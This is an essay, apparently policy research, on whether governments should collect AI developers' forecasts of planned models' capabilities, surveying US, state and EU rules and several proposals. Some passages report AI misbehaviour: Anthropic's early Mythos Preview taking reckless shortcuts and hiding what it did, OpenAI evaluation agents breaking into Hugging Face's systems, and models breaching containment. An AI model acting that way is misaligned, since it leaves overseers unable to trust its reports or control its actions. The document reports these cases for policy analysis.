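# Using Developers' Forecasts of Planned AI Models in Government Risk Assessment

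## How a forecast of a planned model differs from a test result

An advanced AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer's computers adjust during training until the model can do tasks such as predicting text or writing code. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Governments and other outsiders learn what a new model can do mostly from capability evaluations, which are tests of a model that already exists. A tester might give the model a few hundred programming problems, or ask it to break into a practice network, and count how often it succeeds.

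Unlike a test result, a capability forecast is made before the model exists. It is the developer's dated statement of what the model should be able to do, ideally with a range or a probability. Governments need to decide whether to collect such forecasts when they assess the risks of AI and, if so, how to use them. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed risk assessments before training among the standards that developers of the most capable models should meet, and called the practice nascent. They also argued that nobody could reliably predict which models would turn out to be dangerous, and both points still have defenders.

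A test result can be misleading because the testers may have prompted the model badly, or the test may be too easy to tell a strong model from a stronger one. But the model exists, so another tester with access can try again. A forecast predicts a score on some test, so it has the same problems, and the developer may also end up training a different model from the one it planned. Until the model is trained, outsiders can only examine the reasoning behind the forecast.

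### From plan to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages that often overlap. An invented example, Model K, shows what a developer can know at each stage.

In January, the developer is still planning Model K, so there is no model to test. It sets a budget of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training will use), reserves chips and gathers data. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the developer has usually thought about what it will get for the money. It knows its budget, dates and methods, and how its earlier and smaller models turned out. It can use those results to fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size or data.

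Pretraining starts in March. For weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process text, images and other data, from which the model learns general patterns. The developer saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, which are the first versions of Model K that anyone can test. A test in April is still a poor guide to the finished model, because the developer has not yet begun the training that turns the model into a useful assistant.

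Post-training starts in June. Fine-tuning trains the model further on narrower sets of examples. Reinforcement learning rewards it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics. Developers alternate between these methods and tests until they are satisfied, so they now get steady evidence about the model. The model also gains much of its ability during this stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. The January plan is therefore a weaker guide than it would once have been, because the size of the pretraining run, which is easy to fix in advance, now accounts for less of the result.

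Post-training runs have also become large enough to plan and postpone. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). This came close to an assessment before training, but OpenAI wanted evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards, and it published no forecast of the model's abilities. The case also makes it harder to distinguish a planned model from an existing one, because OpenAI could already test the model, Astra, while the version that the larger run would produce was still a plan.

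The developer's staff begin using Model K in September, and the public gets it in November. By then the developer has combined the model with filters, web access, and "scaffolding", which is software that lets it plan and use tools over many steps. These additions can make the system more capable, so a test of the model alone may understate what the system can do. Developers have often given outside testers access around this time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before OpenAI released it.

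### Risks that begin before release

Testing shortly before release makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that AI is different because a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful model or using it in-house.

Theft is the clearest example of a risk that can begin before the final test results. A developer can withdraw a model from public service and tell its own staff to stop using it, but anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they are stored. METR therefore regards training as much harder to reverse than release. The same applies to some degree to a checkpoint halfway through training, if it is already capable. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues,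 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a publicly available one, and may be harder. The argument is therefore about timing, because the exposure starts once the weights are valuable, and a developer that waits for the final test results before choosing its level of security makes that choice late.

Internal use brings other risks. Delaney and colleagues note that an in-house model, and the employees who work with it, may have access to training systems, unpublished code and security controls. Some employees use versions without the usual safety filters. Few outsiders monitor internal use, and it can last a long time before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. The period between first internal use and launch has since tended to shrink, though its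 exact length is often unknown.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software, has a clearer timeline than most models. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and even then gave access only to selected partners. The public knew of the model before the announcement only because of a data leak, which Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March. Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic's staff make heavy use of an internal "Model 2" that the company has no plans to release. A rule that required tests before public release would not cover a model that is never released.

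Anthropic tested Mythos Preview before using it internally, but the tests missed the most concerning behaviour. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff could previously use a new version as soon as the tests during training looked good. Because Mythos Preview showed strong early signs of ability, Anthropic kept it out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of checks. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Monitoring of internal use later revealed that earlier versions of the model took reckless shortcuts to finish tasks and at times tried to obscure what they had done. Anthropic counts a few dozen significant incidents. It attributes the tests' failure to catch this behaviour partly to the short window and the difficulty of imitating long working sessions in a test.

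A capability forecast would not necessarily have done better than the checks, because they missed a tendency of the model, and such a forecast concerns ability. A forecast of an unusually large jump might have led Anthropic to get the checks ready sooner. Anthropic itself concluded that it should have rehearsed them on an earlier version.

Some evaluators would test models earlier. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Testing checkpoints would address part of his concern without a forecast. But it can't give notice before the training run begins, which matters if safeguards take time to build. OpenAI's experience suggests that they do. After agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems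 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it hardened its research systems. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting for the new controls.

### Four kinds of statement about a planned model

Suppose a government asks the developer of Model K in January what to expect next. The developer could give four kinds of answer about the future, only some of which would describe a model's abilities.

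| Statement | Invented example | What would settle it | Capability forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Training starts on 1 March, uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and ends in August." | The record of the run | No |
| Predicted score | "In September Model K will solve 70% of the problems in a named programming test, give or take 8 points." | The test, on the finished model | Yes |
| Probability of crossing a threshold | "There is a 20% chance that the finished Model K will be able to break into well-defended systems without human help." | A judgement about the finished model | Yes |
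| Date of crossing a threshold | "It is as likely as not that one of our models will reach that level by next June." | A judgement about every model the developer has by June | Yes, for a line of models |

From the plan alone, the government has to work out for itself what a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP will be able to do. Developers still guard such details about planned training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives early knowledge of a new pretraining run as an example of information that would help competitors.

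A predicted score is the easiest forecast to check. The "give or take 8 points" is its tolerance range, so the developer is saying that the result should fall between 62% and 78%. But a developer could correctly forecast a near-perfect score and still tell a government almost nothing about risk, if the test is contaminated or can't measure further gains. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a new version from more recent flaws because it feared that the model's training data had contaminated the original. With Model 2, Anthropic is less sure of its risk assessment than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in ability.

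A probability of crossing a threshold is closer to what a government wants to know. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the wording of one, which the company calls Critical. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention; or
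- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

No single score decides whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September, after more tests and expert assessments, that Astra had reached it. If experts need weeks to agree about a model they can already test, a forecast that a planned model will reach the level needs an agreed way to decide whether it came true.

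Forecasts and tests can both be wrong, so a developer can add a safety buffer, which brings safeguards into force before a model reaches the threshold. If the developer of Model K requires stronger security once a model solves 85% of the programming test, and sets a buffer of 10 points, security must be ready at 75%. The central forecast is 70%, but the top of the tolerance range is 78%, so the developer has to start the work in January. OpenAI similarly tightened security around Astra in August before it had confirmed the Critical level, although its evidence came from tests on an existing model.

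Whether or not Model K becomes able to break into well-defended systems, that single outcome cannot show that the 20% forecast was wrong. Outsiders can check a developer's calibration over time, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the developer is well calibrated, about one in five of the events to which it gives a 20% chance should occur. Checking this takes many forecasts. A developer that made six independent, perfectly calibrated forecasts of 20% in a year would still have a 0.8⁶, or about 26%, chance of seeing none of the six events happen. A year without any of them would therefore be only weak evidence that the developer had exaggerated. Real forecasts about one company's models are not independent, so judging its calibration takes even longer.

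Disagreement over the use of capability forecasts comes down to four questions:

- Can anyone predict what a model will be able to do, before its training starts, closely enough to affect a decision about risk?
- Can a government act on a good prediction while the model is still a plan?
- Would developers forecast honestly if a high forecast could bring restrictions on their work?
- Who should see the forecasts, given that competitors could profit from them?

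## What current rules ask about models not yet trained

None of the main American or European AI laws requires developers to forecast what a planned model will be able to do. When lawmakers do ask about future models, they mostly ask whether a developer plans a large training run and how much computing power it will use. The closest thing to a required capability forecast is in a voluntary European code, whose signatories estimate when their models will reach a new level of risk.

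Plans are easier to regulate because a developer can state them in numbers. Take Model K again, with its budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its start date of 1 March. Suppose the developer uses 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and they average 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ per day, so training takes about 145 days. Model K passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, on its third day of training, and 10²⁶, the usual American threshold, on its twenty-ninth. The developer can calculate all of this in January without knowing how good the model will be at hacking.

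### Federal rules in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intention to do so. The order defined these as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Its examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks.

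This definition depends on a model's abilities, which nobody can measure in a planned model, so the order used compute as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company could therefore tell whether it had to report from its compute budget and data alone.

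The reports covered three subjects:

- current and planned training, and the security measures protecting it;
- who held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a finished model do something harmful.

Only the item on training looked ahead, and it asked for a plan.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version. Every quarter, a company would have had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations that it was carrying out or planned to carry out within six months. The same applied to acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Model K's 100,000 chips would be exactly at that limit, so with one more chip the developer would have had to report the cluster too, possibly well before it had decided on a training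 run. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed either threshold.

The notice would have contained little. The bureau would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions could have covered the three subjects in Biden's order, as well as other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. An official could have used that open-ended category to ask what a company expected its next model to be able to do. But the proposal did not list expected capabilities as a subject or set a format for forecasts, such as a named test, a range or a probability.

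The quarterly schedule also left a gap. If Model K's developer had settled its plans in the autumn, it would have had to report them well before training began in March, but if it decided in late January, training could have started before the next notice was due. Because the developer then had 30 days to provide answers, the bureau might not have learned the details until the run was well under way. Requiring notice a fixed number of days before a run would have avoided this problem, but it would have been more awkward for a company that often changes its plans.

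President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. The Commerce Department never issued a final rule. Its 2024 pilot survey of developers therefore remains the closest the federal government has come to getting regular notice of planned training runs.

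The federal government returned to the subject in June 2026, but with an order that applies much later in a model's development. Trump's Executive Order 14409 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable ones, before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). National-security agencies could get early access to the models with the greatest cyber abilities, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Model K's public release is in November, so government access would begin in October, a month after the developer's own staff started using it and too late to affect how the developer protected it during training.

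In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted on 13 October that the administration had not published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which implies that companies may have less choice in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Outsiders can't rule out that officials ask companies about planned models under the unpublished framework, and if officials do, outsiders can't judge the questions or the answers.

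The federal measures since then have added no binding duty to report on planned models. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order imposes no obligations on private parties. It started a 60-day process to draft a new legal definition, which could change the reach of existing laws if Congress adopted it. On the same day six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models.

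Congress could change this. Tam's *United States*, an overview of American rules by a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers, effective from January, in the November 2026 elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote that the shape of the Democrats' AI policy was still unclear on 1 December and suggested that the states might move faster.

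### State laws

An early draft of California's 2024 Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of very large models to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. A developer would have been exempt from most of the bill's duties if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. One way to support this judgement was to show that the planned model would do no better on the relevant benchmarks than a model already known to lack such capabilities.

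That would have been a forecast with legal consequences, and the developer would have had an obvious reason to make it low. Legislators removed the exemption before they passed the bill. The final text required some protections before training started, including cybersecurity measures and the ability to shut the model down, regardless of what the developer expected the model to be able to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

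California did adopt Senate Bill 53, which has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. A company's intentions can therefore bring it under the law, but only once training has begun. The developer of Model K can't avoid the law in March on the grounds that its model has so far used hardly any compute.

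Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must explain in the framework how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and how they review their assessments before they release a model or use it extensively in-house. They do not have to state in the framework when they expect a model to have such capabilities.

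The provision most useful to a government that wants early notice requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to the office. The summaries give the state information about models that the public can't yet use, and could cover a model such as Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2". For Model K, however, the developer's staff start working with the model in September, so the first summary that covers it might not arrive until the autumn. The law does not require the developer to assess a model before training or to include planned models in the summary. A developer might voluntarily mention a planned model, particularly if it is already preparing to use it internally.

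New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register with the state, publish safety frameworks, issue transparency reports about their models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for such reports. A new state office, DIGIT, will oversee the companies, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their frameworks. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration gives New York a list of companies to watch, and incident reports describe past failures, but none of the listed duties requires developers to forecast what a planned model will be able to do.

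Illinois's Senate Bill 315 contains similar requirements and, according to the Paypers, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It differs in requiring an annual independent audit of whether a developer complies, starting in 2028 according to Tam. An auditor might check that a company had made forecasts before each training run, but only if the company had promised to do so in its framework.

The states have therefore gone further than the federal government in imposing binding duties, but they require less information about planned models than the Commerce Department proposed to require in 2024. The proposed federal rule would have required developers to give notice of a training run planned for the next six months, whereas under California's law a planned run creates no duties until training starts.

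### The European Union's notice of large models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act classifies such a model as having systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

Under Article 52 of the Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The duty to notify can therefore arise before the model meets the condition. According to the Act's preamble, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. Model K's compute budget is 50 times the threshold, so its developer arguably knows in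 January that the model will pass it and should notify the Commission before training starts. Even if the two weeks ran only from the day the model passed 10²⁵ operations, the notice would be due by the middle of March.

The notification contains few details of the developer's plan. The developer reports that a large model is coming and includes the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. A developer planning to use 2 × 10²⁵ operations and another planning to use 5 × 10²⁶ would both have to notify the Commission, although their models might differ greatly in ability.

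Article 52 does allow developers to use a capability forecast in one case. A developer may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. If it argues this before the model exists, it has to rely on what it expects the model to be able to do. A low forecast could then relieve the developer of duties, much as it could under the exemption in California's early draft. However, the Commission decides whether to accept the argument, whereas the Californian draft left the first judgement to the developer.

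The Act governs models that developers place on the EU market, so a company that intends to keep a model for its own staff may not have to notify the Commission, even if the model is larger than anything it sells. This is a significant limit because the risks of theft and internal misuse begin before release.

### Forecasts in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice helps developers show that they comply with the Act. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary and lists its signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the one that covers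 forecasts. Meta is not on the list. Developers that have not signed must still obey the Act but can show their compliance in other ways.

Each signatory writes a framework that sorts dangerous abilities into "systemic risk tiers", the Code's term for capability thresholds. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), signatories also estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimates may be "time ranges or probability distributions". Signatories must justify them, including the underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

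Suppose that Model K's developer has defined three tiers of cyber ability, and that its best existing model has reached the first. It might write in its framework that it has a 50% chance of having a second-tier model by next June, with an 80% range from this October to the following December. This capability forecast covers the developer's whole line of models. The developer need not state whether Model K or its successor will reach the second tier, or what Model K will score on any test. An official who reads the framework learns roughly when to expect a second-tier model, but would have to combine the forecast with the Article 52 notice to guess which training run might produce it.

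Signatories give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. They must reassess it at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. A developer that updated its framework in February could therefore be planning Model K the following January with an estimate that is eleven months old. Some signatories have published estimates of this kind, but the Code lets them withhold sensitive parts of a framework from the public.

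Measure 3.1 mentions forecasting in a weaker sense. It calls on signatories to gather model-independent information about a risk and lists methods for doing so. One is "forecasting of general trends", such as trends in algorithmic efficiency, compute use, data and energy. A signatory may choose other methods instead, such as literature reviews or expert interviews. A forecast that training compute will triple in a year would count, although it describes the industry's inputs and not what any model will be able to do with them.

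The Code also covers forecasts that turn out too low. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for, among other things, improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment. This margin works like the safety buffer in the Model K example, and a developer can apply it without predicting a date.

### The proposal for industry-wide forecasts

Measure 1.1(2)(c) lets signatories use aggregate forecasts and surveys that they produce with other developers. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed this option at its third meeting, on 27 March 2026. According to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, by the civil-society project CADE, participants discussed how to estimate when AI systems might become capable enough to pose systemic risks. One method they considered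 was to combine companies' estimates into an overall industry view.

Under this idea, signatories would answer a set of questions twice a year, and the organisers would aggregate and anonymise the answers. Signatories worried about the frequency and about compliance. The first worry is understandable, because the Code requires them to revisit their frameworks only once a year at minimum. On compliance, a company could reasonably want to know what happens if its October answer contradicts the estimate in its February framework. The company may have learned something since, but a regulator could read the difference as a sign that the framework is out of date.

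Under the Code, signatories define their own tiers, which makes their forecasts hard to combine. One company's second tier may describe an ability that another places in its third, so averaging their dates would mix forecasts of different events. The questions for a combined forecast would need to name a common ability or test, and the companies would have to make new estimates for it instead of copying those in their frameworks.

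Aggregation can also hide what a government most needs to know. Suppose that five companies each state the probability that one of their models will reach a certain level of cyber ability within six months:

- If all five answer 20%, the average is 20%. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one company gets there is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.
- If one company answers 80% and the other four answer 5%, the average is again 20%. The chance that at least one gets there is now at least 80%, and about 84% if the outcomes are independent.

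An official who sees only the average can't tell these cases apart, although the second calls for an urgent conversation with one company. Publishing the highest answer as well would help, even without the company's name, but there are so few leading developers that readers might guess who gave it. The companies use similar methods and chips, so their outcomes are not independent, and the true chance in the first case is probably between 20% and 67%.

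The exercise would still have some value, because a government that saw the average jump from 20% to 50% in half a year would learn that the industry as a whole expected faster progress. It would be more useful for decisions about the government's own preparations, such as how many testers to hire, than for decisions about a particular training run.

There is no public sign that the AI Office has adopted or dropped the exercise. The taskforce met again on 17 July 2026. Neither of CADE's two accounts of that meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* and *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, reports any discussion of aggregate forecasts. The AI Office presented ways to assess risk using information about how people use released models. Participants also discussed copyright and "marginal-risk" clauses,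 under which a developer might change its approach to safety because a competitor has deployed a dangerous system. The AI Office said that developers should rely on such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. It published its own report on 3 August, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article in the German trade publication Digital-Magazin that describes the same subjects. On safety, the July meeting moved from the March proposal's subject, models that did not yet exist, towards evidence gathered after release.

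The AI Office's enforcement so far has also concentrated on existing models. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Office later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response.

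Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. It could probably use this power to ask a signatory for the reasoning behind an estimate in its framework, because the Code requires the signatory to justify that estimate. A request for forecasts of every planned model would be harder to defend, since neither the Act nor the Code requires a developer to make them.

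### The Seoul commitments

The clearest international reference to assessment before training is in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Meta, agreed to at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment "and, as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to monitor how close a model is to a threshold at which its risks would become intolerable.

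Assessing the risks of an untrained model is hard without some view of what it will be able to do, so the promise implies a capability forecast. It does not require the company to write that forecast down, quantify it or send it to a government. The companies did agree to publish information about how they carry out the commitments, and to share more detailed information that they could not publish with trusted bodies, including their home governments. But the words "as appropriate" let each company decide whether to assess risks before training at all.

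| Rule and status | What it asks about the future | Who receives it | When | Plan or capability forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Planned training of models above the compute threshold | Commerce Department | On a continuing basis | Plan |
| Commerce Department's proposed rule (2024, never final) | Training runs and large clusters planned within six months | Commerce Department | Every quarter, with 30 days to answer follow-up questions | Plan; follow-up questions could have sought a forecast |
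| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Nothing about untrained models in the published descriptions | Federal agencies, which get access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | Neither |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Risks from internal use, where the developer has assessed them | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Neither |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No forecast of planned models; frameworks describe future procedures | DIGIT and the public | Registration by 1 January 2027; incident reports within 72 hours | Neither |
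| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar to California and New York, with audits of compliance | Not comparable: no forecast to file | Audits every year from 2028 | Neither |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | Whether a model will pass 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Within two weeks after the developer knows | Plan; a claim that the model is exempt may rest on a forecast |
| Code of Practice, Measure 1.1(2)(c) (voluntary) | When the developer will have a model above its highest tier so far | AI Office | Within five business days after the developer confirms its framework; reassessed at least yearly | Capability forecast, for a line of models |
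| Code of Practice, Measure 3.1 (voluntary) | General trends, as one optional method | The developer itself, for its risk assessment | During each full risk assessment | Neither; mainly forecasts of inputs |
| Signatory Taskforce exercise (discussed March 2026) | When systems across the industry may reach risky levels of ability | Presumably the AI Office and signatories | Twice a year | Capability forecast, aggregated and anonymised |
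| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Risks of a model before and during training, "as appropriate" | No required recipient | The company decides | Implies a capability forecast but does not require one in writing |

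## The case for filing capability forecasts with the government

In January, the developer of Model K already has some idea of what the model will be able to do in September, but officials don't unless the developer tells them. People who want developers to file capability forecasts argue that the government needs this information early, because hiring testers, preparing cyber defences or writing rules takes months. They also argue that sharing it would be little burden for the developer. They disagree about how much power the government should have once it has the forecast. Some want officials to read it and prepare, while others want a regulator to be able to refuse permission to train the model.

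### The foresight gap

In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that the British government could not see advances in AI capabilities coming and so could not prepare for them, a problem they called the "foresight gap". Their main example was the launch of ChatGPT, which surprised regulators and education officials and led to hasty policymaking. They also pointed out that public information was becoming scarcer, since OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's compute and design.

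Mulani and Whittlestone thought the delay between developing a new capability and announcing it might grow. It has since tended to shrink, but was still at least six weeks for Mythos Preview, as Delaney and colleagues note.

Shortly after three leading developers promised the British government "early access" to their models, Mulani and Whittlestone wanted written reports as well. Developers can run tests that officials lack the skill or staff to run, and officials cannot learn some facts about a model, such as the compute used to train it, by using it. Developers can also submit a report before the model is finished.

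The proposal, based on interviews with policy researchers, officials and developers' staff, is for a voluntary pilot. For its largest or most general models, a developer would send the government a "training run report" before training and add to it during training, before release and after release. If possible, officials would get the first version at least one month before training, which for Model K means by 1 February. A policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports and advise regulators, standards bodies and national-security planners.

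The February version would contain little about the model's capabilities, because most of the report consists of test results and there would be nothing to test. The developer could describe the model's intended uses, the benchmarks for tasks it was expected to perform, the planned compute, and the number, type and location of the chips. Mulani and Whittlestone expected officials to forecast capabilities from the compute figures, and did not ask for a predicted score or a probability. The government would therefore be forecasting with less information than the developer has.

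### Eight things to share before training

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) asked for the developer's own forecast. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, started from the Seoul commitments and listed eight things a developer could share. The table fills in his list for Model K.

| What the developer could share | Invented entry for Model K | How the government could use it |
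|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | 1 March to August | Keep testers free in September |
| Compute | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | See which legal thresholds the run will pass |
| Pretraining data | 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), with no biological sequences | Judge whether the model might gain dangerous biological skills |
| Expected capability and risk | 70% on the programming test, give or take 8 points; a 20% chance of being able to break into well-defended systems | Prepare cyber defences |
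| How the developer will monitor training | Tests at three checkpoints | Know when to expect news |
| The computing cluster | 100,000 chips at one site, which the developer owns and runs on gas | Assess threats to the site and estimate emissions |
| Security | Guards, staff vetting and limits on who can copy the weights | Offer help from security agencies |
| Who will test the model, and with what time and resources | An in-house team and two outside organisations, for six weeks | Check later whether the developer kept its word |

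Belfield claims three benefits. First, outside testers can plan their work if they know when training will end, and police forces, schools and job centres can prepare for the model's effects. He adds that developers have their own reasons to give notice, because a government with no warning might overreact when the model appears. Second, he expects risks to be managed better, because an official who knows what a model will probably be able to do can help protect it during training. Third, he expects companies to be more accountable, because anyone with the filing can compare what a company said it would do with what it did.

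His most distinctive suggestion is to check the entries against one another. The dates, the compute and the amount of data should be roughly in proportion, and they should fit the capability the developer expects. Officials can have more confidence in each entry if they all agree, and have a reason to ask questions if they don't.

For Model K, part of this check is arithmetic. The run needs about 145 days, so if it starts on 1 March and never stops, it finishes on 23 July. An end date in August is consistent with this and leaves some time for interruptions. If the filing instead gave an end date of 31 May, the cluster could perform only about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations by then, so either the compute figure would be too high or the developer would have left some chips out of the filing.

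The expected capability is harder to check. Suppose the developer's last model used a tenth of the compute and solved 50% of the programming test. If the filing predicted only 52% for Model K, an official might suspect the developer of understating the new model's ability. But the developer might have a good explanation, such as a decision to train on less code and more biology. Experts disagree about how well scaling laws predict a particular skill. The check could also miss gains from better post-training, which may need little extra compute. A developer that wanted to deceive the government could also invent a consistent set of figures for a smaller run.

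Belfield accepts that training runs and scaling laws are "not an exact science" and that surprises will happen, so his list includes the plan for monitoring the model during training. He answers the objection that filing would be a burden by saying that companies already hold all of this information, and that the paperwork would cost a small fraction of the training run. The first point is convincing for dates, chips and locations. For expected capability, he argues that companies need such predictions to fulfil the Seoul commitments. That shows that companies ought to have forecasts, but not that every company makes them.

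### An application to train

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes in detail how a regulator could use forecasts. Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, based his design mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Developers would need approval from a hypothetical Federal AI Administration before training a model and again before releasing it, because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists.

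The process starts while the developer is still designing the model. The developer discusses the project informally with the regulator and then reports the total compute it plans to use for pretraining and fine-tuning. Projects above 10²⁶ operations need approval. The regulator can also include a smaller project if the developer expects unusual capabilities or is trying a new design. Salvador considers the compute threshold a hard problem because better methods let developers build more capable models with less compute. Mistral-7B, a model from late 2023 with 7 billion weights, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

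For most projects above the threshold, the regulator would set up a Board of independent machine-learning experts, its own senior officials and any consultants the Board asks for. The Board would decide how closely to supervise the project by considering how experienced the developer is, how novel the design is and how soon the developer wants to release the model.

The developer then submits a Training Authorization Application, which has five parts:

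- **Model details:** the design, the training data and how the developer plans to release the model. The developer marks whatever it considers a trade secret.
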